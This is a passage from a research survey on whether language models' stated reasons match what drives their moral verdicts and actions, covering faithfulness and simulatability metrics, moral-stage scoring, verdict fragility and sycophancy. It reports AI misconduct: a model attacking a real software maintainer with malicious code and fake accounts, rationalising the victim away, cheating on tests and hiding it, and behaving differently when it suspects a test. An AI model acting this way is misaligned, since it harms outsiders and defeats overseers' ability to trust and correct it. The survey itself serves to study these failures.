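| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
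| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| **Faithfulness** | **0.72** | | **−0.34** | | **0.45** | |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the rewritten question left out the men's wealth, it often named the one who had asked for help, although the situation was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest a respectable reason that the model didn't give: safety training had made it less likely to judge people when a question mentions their social identity.

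GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question even though it almost never mentioned wealth, which had a substantial effect on its answers. A correlation across three features can be high despite a serious omission. The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation gets the direction of an effect right. Citing wealth in the rich man's favour would score the same as citing it against him, so the method tests only part of a feature-based explanation.

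Across 30 social-bias questions, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The ranking is uncertain because the samples were small. On the bias questions, the 90% intervals were 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. In one medical case, Claude's explanations cited the patient's refusal of further treatment 96% of the time but never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had three times the effect.

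### Predicting the next verdict

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this test, called counterfactual simulatability. An observer reads a model's answer and explanation, then infers how it would answer other questions. A good explanation should allow inferences about many new cases, and those inferences should be correct.

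An observer might have guessed correctly without the explanation, however. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure how much the explanation adds:

1. The model under test judges a case and explains its verdict.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the case, the verdict and a similar new case. It guesses how the first model will judge the new case.
3. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation.
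4. The model under test judges the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, NSG is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, which means that wrong predictions have fallen by about 27%. The same eight-point rise from 0.90 would give an NSG of 0.80, because only ten points were available. An NSG of 0 means that the explanation didn't help, and a negative NSG means that it made the predictions worse.

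Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six contain records used for yes-or-no predictions: whether a patient has heart disease, whether a patient has diabetes, whether breast cancer returned, whether an employee will leave, whether someone earns more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer opened a deposit. The seventh, Moral Machine, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

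For the six sets of records, the new case is another record that differs in at most two features, which avoids impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried Matton's method of changing one feature at a time, it produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. For Moral Machine, they generated dilemmas and paired those that involved the same types of people in different numbers.

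The study covered 18 models: six sizes of Qwen 3, four of Gemma 3, three GPT-5 models, three Claude 4.5 models and two Gemini 3 models. Five other models or versions of these models served as predictors, and the results are averages over all five. Each tested model judged each case once, sometimes giving its explanation before the answer and sometimes after.

### How much the explanations helped

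All 18 models had a positive NSG overall. The lowest was 11.0%, for the smallest Qwen 3 model, whose explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5%. The highest was 36.5%, for Gemma 3 4B, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28.4%. Larger Qwen 3 models scored higher than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Letting GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer made little difference.

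The subject of the cases mattered more. Averaged over the 18 models, NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes cases but 6.0% on the Moral Machine dilemmas. All four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models had negative scores on the dilemmas, meaning that their stated reasons made their verdicts harder to predict. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, despite scoring 33.7% overall.

Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in too many ways to show why moral explanations did worse. They also paired the dilemmas by a different method from all the other cases. Still, scores on the social-bias questions were similarly low, at 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. A high average over medical and business cases is no reason to trust a model's moral explanations.

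They also counted explanations as highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. Across the ten models with reported figures, the share ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4% and GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. The label is slightly too strong, because some of these predictors may have been wrong before they read the explanation.

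Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should take this variation into account. By asking the questions repeatedly, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

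### The car that stayed on course until the sexes changed

In one dilemma, a car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The men and women have matching occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. GPT-5.2 explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people, and Claude cited a principle against actively causing harm. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing, both models chose to swerve.

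These verdicts fit a preference for sparing women, which neither explanation mentioned. But they don't prove that the stated reason played no part. Suppose a model gives staying on course a weight of 1 and sparing women a weight of 2. In the original dilemma, both reasons favour continuing. After the swap, sparing women favours swerving and outweighs staying on course by 2 to 1. With these weights, staying on course did count towards the decision, but the explanation was incomplete. If staying on course had a weight of 0, the model would give the same two verdicts, and its explanation would also be unsound. A dilemma with men in both groups could help to distinguish these two cases.

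The reversal could also be chance, since each model judged each version only once, though two models are less likely to reverse in the same way by chance. In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 said it was choosing arbitrarily. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell with their method whether this was true, because that would require asking the model many times.

In a second example, two features changed together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a management job earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It made the opposite prediction for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but because both changed, the pair of cases can't show which made the difference. Across all the income cases, changes in education and occupation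 were more likely than other changes to accompany a highly misleading explanation, while changes in race, sex or age were not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant features, rather than hiding a bias.

### Do models know their own reasons?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor as much as the model's own. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same verdict. In all five families, NSG was higher with the models' own explanations, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

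One example from the paper shows how this can happen. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation was mainly her short time at the company, while Claude's was her low salary and junior position, given her age and education. In the new case, the employee had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both of these verdicts right when they were given each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

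Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, meaning information about it that no outside observer has. Private reasoning that a model writes before answering might explain part of the advantage, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they do no such reasoning.

A simpler account is that a model's general beliefs shape both its verdict and its explanation. If GPT-5.2 has learned that new employees often leave, that belief could influence its prediction and also appear in its explanation. The explanation would then fit GPT-5.2's verdict better than Claude's, even though GPT-5.2 had not examined how it reached that verdict. If a model wrote its explanation first, the explanation may also have influenced the verdict directly.

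The advantage of a model's own explanations over other models' was also small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. In every family, other models' explanations gave about 90% of the benefit. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the advantage was only 0.9 points. Hong and Roth (2026) found something similar in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which used reading-comprehension questions and older, smaller models. When a predictor was given reasoning written by Llama 3 8B, the share of answers it matched exactly rose by 24.0 points for Llama 3 8B and by an average of 18.2 points for other models.

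Karvonen and colleagues tested privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict itself and the other from the same amount of data. If a model had private information about itself, it should have predicted itself better than the other model could. Neither did. These were small models making predictions rather than giving explanations, so the result doesn't contradict the one from Mayne and colleagues, but it does suggest that a model can learn much of what it knows about itself from the outside. (Some introspection experiments look for such knowledge more directly, inside the model.)

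### Why a predictive explanation can be wrong

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict a model's behaviour. But an explanation can do this without reporting what caused the verdict. Suppose a model judges whether employees will leave by their salary alone, but says it uses their seniority. Executives rarely have low salaries, so the false explanation would predict the model's verdicts well in realistic cases. An executive on a low salary would expose the error, but Mayne and colleagues give this as an example of an unrealistic case to avoid. Shapley values that average over realistic situations have the same weakness. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the similar point that two scientific models can match a phenomenon everywhere and still differ in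 structure.

Prediction can also fail when the explanation is accurate. Mayne and colleagues take an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. That explanation gives an observer little help in predicting the model's answer about a pea and a dollar bill, unless the observer knows what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Moral explanations often leave a similar gap. "I chose the less harmful option" may be true, but to predict the model's other choices, a listener also needs to know what it counts as harm.

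Some of the measured gain may have little to do with the reasons given. The predictors tended to expect a change of verdict where there was none. In cases where the verdict stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% of the time with it. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as the explanations correcting an error. But an explanation could have this effect just by making the verdict sound firm, which would help explain why other models' explanations worked nearly as well.

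The score also depends on the predictor. Averaged over the tested models, the three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 percentage points from the explanations, and the two stronger ones gained about 5. The corresponding NSG is about a third for the weaker predictors and just under a quarter for the stronger ones.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues warn that a language model acting as the predictor may barely use the explanation. They had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the predictors were right more than 70% of the time from only a task description and the category names, because they could solve the task themselves. Explanations improved this only slightly. NSG subtracts the accuracy achieved without an explanation, so such predictors don't inflate the score. But a predictor that ignores explanations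 would produce an NSG of 0 even if the explanations were faithful. Human predictors are a useful check, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) included them alongside language models. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

### Newer models and different cases

Mayne and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2026. Later tests cover some newer models, all with publicly available weights, and use different kinds of cases.

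| Models tested | Cases | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families | All seven datasets | 11% to 37% |
| The same 18 | Diabetes | 43% on average |
| The same 18 | Moral Machine | 6% on average |
| Qwen 3 32B; Gemma 3 27B | Social-bias questions | 9.4%; 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B; Qwen3.5-27B; Gemma-4-12B | Social-bias questions | 0.6%; 5.4%; 10.2% |
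| Qwen3.5-9B; Gemma-4-12B | Questions with a planted hint | −8.3%; −19.0% |

The last two rows come from Luo and colleagues. The negative scores are for questions they selected because a hint had changed the model's answer, so these scores reflect difficult cases rather than typical ones. The score for Qwen3.5-9B is statistically compatible with zero.

Luo and colleagues applied a slightly modified version of Matton's measure to the same social-bias questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.78, Qwen3.5-27B 0.73 and Gemma-4-12B 0.62, the reverse of the NSG ranking. The margins of error overlap, so neither ranking is certain, but a developer who wanted the model with the most faithful explanations would choose a different one depending on which measure they used.

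The least encouraging results concern everyday requests. Karvonen and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours from conversations with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, and edited the prompts to test what caused each one. They then gave the models' explanations to five predictors of varying strength, but the explanations did not consistently help any of them. In a related experiment, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts and mentioned the show's popularity in its reasoning. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

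Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A patient record lists a few features, and nearly all of them are plausible reasons. In an ordinary conversation, almost anything could influence the model's answer, including the order of a list, which is unlikely to appear among its stated reasons. A request for moral advice looks more like an ordinary conversation than a patient record. The choice of cases matters even with records. The NSG of Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues allowed the new case to differ in more features.

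A tester can also ask the model how to change the case. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models propose a small edit to the input that would reverse their own prediction, then checks whether it does. The model must therefore make a specific, testable claim, such as "I would have advised you to keep asking if she had not refused."

### Making the verdict fit the reasons

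If an explanation leaves out something that influenced the verdict, developers can try to improve the explanation or remove the influence. Luo and colleagues remove the influence by having a second language model list the features of the question and delete those that the explanation doesn't credit. The original model then answers the shortened question without seeing its earlier response. For example, if a model's explanation for keeping the car on course was that swerving is worse, with no mention of sex, the model would have to answer again from a question that doesn't state who is male or female.

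On the questions with planted hints, this raised Matton's measure from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. NSG rose from negative values to 21% and 13%. The improvement was smaller and less consistent on the social-bias questions. Qwen3.5-9B's explanations cited different features each time, so new hidden influences appeared about as fast as the method removed old ones. The method also doesn't correct explanations that cite a reason with no influence.

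Luo and colleagues designed the method on the assumption that hidden influences often should not affect the decision. That assumption fits a hiring decision influenced by an applicant's gender. But a model can also fail to mention something that should count. If the model took a patient's refusal into account without saying so, the method would delete the refusal from the question, and the model might then advise the nurse to keep urging the patient.

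## Whether models act on the moral reasons they state

A model that advises a nurse to respect a patient's refusal might still pressure the patient if it controlled a care robot. The nurse could not tell from the advice, however sound and well argued, how the model would act. Researchers have looked for gaps between what models say and what they do by comparing the reasons models write about a dilemma with the options they choose, and by studying models that can act on computer systems.

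### Scoring reasons by moral stage

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed people about moral dilemmas and sorted their reasons into six stages of development. In the best-known dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. Someone who says Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison is at one of the first two stages, which concern punishment and self-interest. Stages 3 and 4 concern social expectations and rules, and Stages 5 and 6 concern abstract principles, such as a right to life.

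Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, applied this scale to 13 language models. Each model answered six dilemmas, including Heinz's and the trolley problem, three times under each of three prompts: a plain question, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. They then had another language model assign a stage to each of the more than 600 responses. They tried three judge models, whose average scores ranged only from 5.35 to 5.47.

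The judges put 86% of the responses at Stage 5 or 6. About 20% of human adults reason at those stages, and half reason at Stage 4. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, and no model averaged below 5. The type of prompt made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that models have learned to talk like mature moral reasoners, without reasoning like them, because training rewards ethical-sounding answers.

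Some of the published figures conflict. One table shows 10% of responses at Stage 4, but a chart shows Stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% of each model's responses, which would be less than 2% of the total. The 13 models' scores average 5.4, but the table implies an average of 5.1. In both sets of figures, most responses are at the top of the scale.

Kasat and colleagues then compared the stage of each response with the action it recommended, treating principled rule-breaking as the choice that fits the highest stages. Reasons and choices were strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to Stage 3 or 4. The mismatch between reasons and choices was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained to reason at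 length.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kohlberg's stages classify a person's reasons, and people can follow a rule for reasons at the highest stage. A doctor who tells a patient a painful truth obeys the rule against lying, but may do it out of respect for the patient's dignity. In the study's dilemma about a truthful doctor, nearly every model followed the rule, while in the trolley, stolen food and broken promise dilemmas nearly every model broke one. Some of the apparent mismatch may therefore come from the dilemmas. These results also count against the paper's claim that models respond to every dilemma in the same way, since their choices changed between dilemmas even though the stage barely did.

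A scale made for humans is also a doubtful measure of whether a model reasons. Children move up the stages as they grow, but there is no obvious reason a model trained on adults' writing would have to pass through the lower ones. Kasat and colleagues concede that the top stages closely resemble what developers reward in training, so high scores may show only that models were trained to give the kind of answers the scale ranks highest. As a partial check, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, which had less training on moral language and, they say, scored lower. But its average of 5.33 is higher than those of six other models in the study.

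The more basic problem for feature-based explanations is that a stage of moral reasoning doesn't identify the feature behind a decision. Someone can cite harm in one dilemma and a promise in another and be at Stage 5 both times. The study is good evidence that models use the language of moral principles almost everywhere, but it can't show which considerations they rely on.

### Agreeing on the verdict for different reasons

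*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons people and models give for their moral judgments. Three people and seven models judged each of 500 short cases selected from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral questions. For three of the five types of case, they also chose their reasons from a fixed list, which makes the reasons easy to compare.

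The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, agreed with the majority of people in 88% to 89% of cases. The reasons they gave differed more from people's than their verdicts did. In one case, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and gets the answer, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas all the models called it morally wrong.

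The same difference appeared across the cases about duties and excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. When people named a principle behind these judgments, it was most often keeping promises. The models cited that principle much less and put more weight on harm, respect and justice.

If a model rejects the toll excuse because of the theft rather than because the excuse is irrelevant, its verdict won't reveal the flaw in its reasoning. The same model might accept "No because I borrowed this car", which is just as irrelevant but involves no theft. Machidon and colleagues did not test this variation. They note that they compared the reasons models express, which may not be the ones that produced the verdicts.

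People also disagreed with each other about reasons. A common measure of overlap divides the number of principles that both parties chose by the number that either chose. In the cases about duties, the average overlap was 0.27 between two people and 0.24 between a person and a model, so a model's reasons matched a person's almost as closely as another person's did. The three strongest models overlapped with each other by 0.48. Someone who consulted several of them would therefore hear much the same reasons each time and might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

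### When the facts stay the same and the verdict changes

If a model's verdict depends on the features it cites, retelling the case with the same features should not change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, similar to the posts Karvonen and colleagues used. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

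| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark that accuses or defends the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The position of the instructions | 22.5% |
| The request, with open advice instead of a verdict | 55.0% |

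Trivial edits changed the verdicts no more than repeating the question did, so the models were not reacting to every change of wording. Retelling the story from another point of view changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Those versions also dropped the forum's slang, which may account for part of the effect. Two human reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

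In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's request for a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models assigned no fault to anyone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models assigned fault to him. DeepSeek's explanation was that he had tried to influence her decision instead of respecting her autonomy, and Claude's was that he was paternalistic. Both explanations fit his behavior, but it was the same in the first version. His lack of doubt may be legitimate evidence about him. If so, an accurate explanation would have to mention it, because his treatment of her autonomy can't explain why the verdict changed.

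When models were asked to explain their reasons before giving a verdict, more than a fifth of the verdicts changed, well above the 8.3% expected from asking again. More verdicts also spread the blame or found no one at fault. Reasons that a model writes first can therefore affect its verdict. But four models designed to reason at length were still unstable, changing 19.4% of their verdicts. Three of these models rechecked their conclusions in their written reasoning, usually on the cases where models disagreed most, so rechecking seems to be more a sign that a case is hard than a way of resolving it.

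The largest change came when the prompt gave only the story and didn't ask for a verdict. The share of responses blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth gave no verdict. These figures are rough, because another model inferred the verdicts from free-form advice, and two people doing the same task agreed on the category only 66% of the time. But a user who asks a model for advice may get a much gentler judgment than one who asks who is to blame, and the reasons may sound convincing in both cases.

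### Changing a verdict under pressure

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied a cruder influence. They told nine models that experts, or most people, favoured the answer the model hadn't given, and offered no argument for it. They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, each with two options. Their measure compares how often pressure corrects a wrong answer with how often it spoils a right one:

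A = (share of wrong answers corrected) / (share of right answers abandoned)

A model that used its own knowledge to decide when to yield to pressure would score well above 1. The nine models averaged 1.58 on factual questions but 1.04 on moral questions, where they corrected 36.8% of wrong answers and abandoned 37.1% of right ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models do not distinguish moral pressure toward a right answer from moral pressure toward a wrong one.

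That conclusion is not secure, because before any pressure the models got only 50.3% of the moral questions right, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers match the answer key only by chance, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random samples of the same judgments. Pressure should then overturn about the same share of each, and A will be close to 1 however carefully the model considers what it is told. The low accuracy is puzzling, since the models that Machidon and colleagues tested matched the human majority on 79% to 89% of cases from the same collection. The two studies used different models and selected their cases differently, but the questions or the answer key may also partly explain the low accuracy.

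The rate at which models changed their verdicts doesn't depend on which answers the key marks as correct. On average, the models gave up more than a third of their moral verdicts because of an endorsement with no reason attached. The rate ranged from about 10% for Llama-3.1-70B to over 60% for GPT-4o-mini. Asking for reasoning first raised the average to about half. Whatever reasons the models had for their original verdicts often did not stop them from changing those verdicts.

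Kim and Flanigan also examined 500 pieces of written reasoning in which a model had given in to misleading pressure. In 82% of the moral cases, the pressure had distorted the reasoning. In another 16%, the reasoning reached the answer in the key, but the model then gave the other one. The argument supports the verdict in the first kind of case, while in the second a careful reader could notice that the two conflict. The labels "correct" and "misleading" still depend on the doubtful answer key, but the difference between the two patterns also appears in models that act.

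### A model that called an attack harmful and carried on

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

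During the run, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. If it believed this, its conduct might have been a reasonable response to a factual mistake, and correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at AISI with a replay in which no action could reach the real internet:

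1. Take the model's summary of its own work, from just before it submitted the code, and remove misleading words such as "persona".
2. Add between 0 and 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. Let the model continue its task from the edited summary, and record whether it carries on with the attack.
4. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

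With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its conduct did not change. Even with all 16, it carried on with the attack in every one of the 25 runs. (The count includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one.)

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and it carried on in only 3 of 25 runs. They find it worrying that the instruction ever failed. It is at least as worrying that the instruction usually stopped the model when the reasons behind it never had. In feature-based terms, the presence of a real victim changed how the model judged the attack but had no measurable effect on whether it attacked.

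Five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would harm a real person. Only Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on what the models are asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

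### What the models wrote while they acted

Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, the model's written reasoning contained no moral reason to compare with its conduct. A harm that a model can identify when asked may not come up while it is working.

When Mythos 5 did discuss the maintainer, it often argued, on weak grounds, that the person was simulated. When asked directly, it cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it reasoned that a proper test would never permit an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the test. This assumes that the attack was permitted, which was the point in dispute. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument,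 all supporting the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help a model finish its task.

Such reasoning can also mislead an overseer. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which an automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

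Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges to see how common the conduct was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
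| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but the reason GPT-5.5 gave for holding back was mostly that the attack was difficult. If that is accurate, it might attack an easier target, or a more capable successor might attack. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results of its actions in the simulation were fabricated.

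### False explanations and judgments without force

Judging that "this would harm a real person" is different from explaining one's own conduct by saying "I stopped because it would harm a real person". Someone can make the judgment sincerely and still act against it, which philosophers call weakness of will. For example, a smoker can truthfully say that cigarettes are ruining her health and then light another. But if she says she smokes only to keep a friend company, and she smokes just as much alone, her explanation is false.

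When researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack, it gave a judgment but didn't claim that the judgment had guided its actions, so the mismatch between the two doesn't show that it misreported its reasons. An earlier AISI test comes closer to showing a false report. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

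Calling a program's judgment sincere doesn't have to imply that the program has feelings or convictions. A tester can check whether the judgment stays the same when the question is reworded, and whether it changes when the relevant facts change. Mythos 5 passed the second test, since its judgment became more accurate as the model received more clarifications. A stock phrase about harm, such as moral ventriloquism would produce, would not have changed with the evidence. The tester has to change the same facts while the model is acting to find out whether the judgment governs its conduct, and Mythos 5 failed that test.

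To detect a false explanation, a tester has to change the feature that the model cited as its reason and check whether the model's action changes, as Matton and colleagues did with the features of their questions. Campolo's robot, which cites respect when habit determined its choice, would fail this test even if its judgment about respect were sincere.

A further finding complicates the comparison with weakness of will. In the runs with 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after every step, and it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Its judgment may therefore have changed during the task, much as people who give in to temptation often first persuade themselves that their case is an exception. If so, the model acted more in line with its beliefs at the time than the first comparison suggests, and the fault lay in how it formed those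 beliefs.

The difference affects what developers should fix. If the model identifies the harm and acts anyway, they need to strengthen the connection between its judgments and its actions. If its reasoning explains the harm away, they need to stop rewarding convenient conclusions. More accurate self-explanations would help overseers notice either fault but wouldn't correct it.

### Teaching a model the reasons

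Training can help models act on moral reasons, at least in some settings. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. They had practised reasoning about other people's choices and behaved better in their own, a kind of transfer that was missing in the AISI incident. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

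Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on cases that resembled the test. This improved their test scores but not their performance in separate audits. The models seem to have learned how to behave in those cases without learning what the cases had in common. Someone who saw only the test scores might have judged the two kinds of training equally effective.

The experiment shows that training on reasons can improve behavior, but it doesn't establish that a trained model's stated reason produced any particular choice. The training may have made the models more cautious in general. A fictional dilemma also presents its moral question openly, whereas the question came up for Mythos 5 in the middle of a long technical task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to direct questions than to such tasks, though they couldn't check this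 without access to the training details.

Anthropic's later models attacked much less often in AISI's simulations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later models raised it much more often. If Opus 5.5 held back because it suspected a test, but said that it did so to protect a stranger, its explanation would be false, even though its behaviour in the simulation would look the same as if the explanation were true.

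## Looking inside the model for the reasons it used

Opus 5.5's internal activity might show whether it held back because it suspected a test. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the next word. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record these numbers and change them while the model runs.

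### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for a patient's refusal, they would record the activations on many cases, label each case by whether the patient refused, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe also works on new cases, the activations contain information about refusals.

The model may still not use that information. Suppose its internal state were just two numbers, one for the harm of a missed dose and one for refusal, and it advised a nurse to keep urging the patient whenever the first number was above 2. A probe could detect every refusal, but refusals would not affect the advice.

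To test for an effect, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output, which they call steering. The usual method adds a vector to the activations x:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is often the average activation in cases with the feature minus the average in cases without it, and α sets the strength of the push. In the two-number model, steering the refusal number would leave the advice unchanged, correctly showing that the model does not use refusal to decide its advice.

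Steering can also mislead. Suppose the model would stop urging if the refusal number rose above 5, but the number never exceeds 1 in real cases. Raising the number above 5 would reverse the advice, even though no real refusal ever has. Steering therefore shows only that a feature can influence a verdict. To find out whether the feature influenced a particular verdict, researchers would have to remove it from that case, and even then they could miss its effect if another reason was enough to produce the same verdict.

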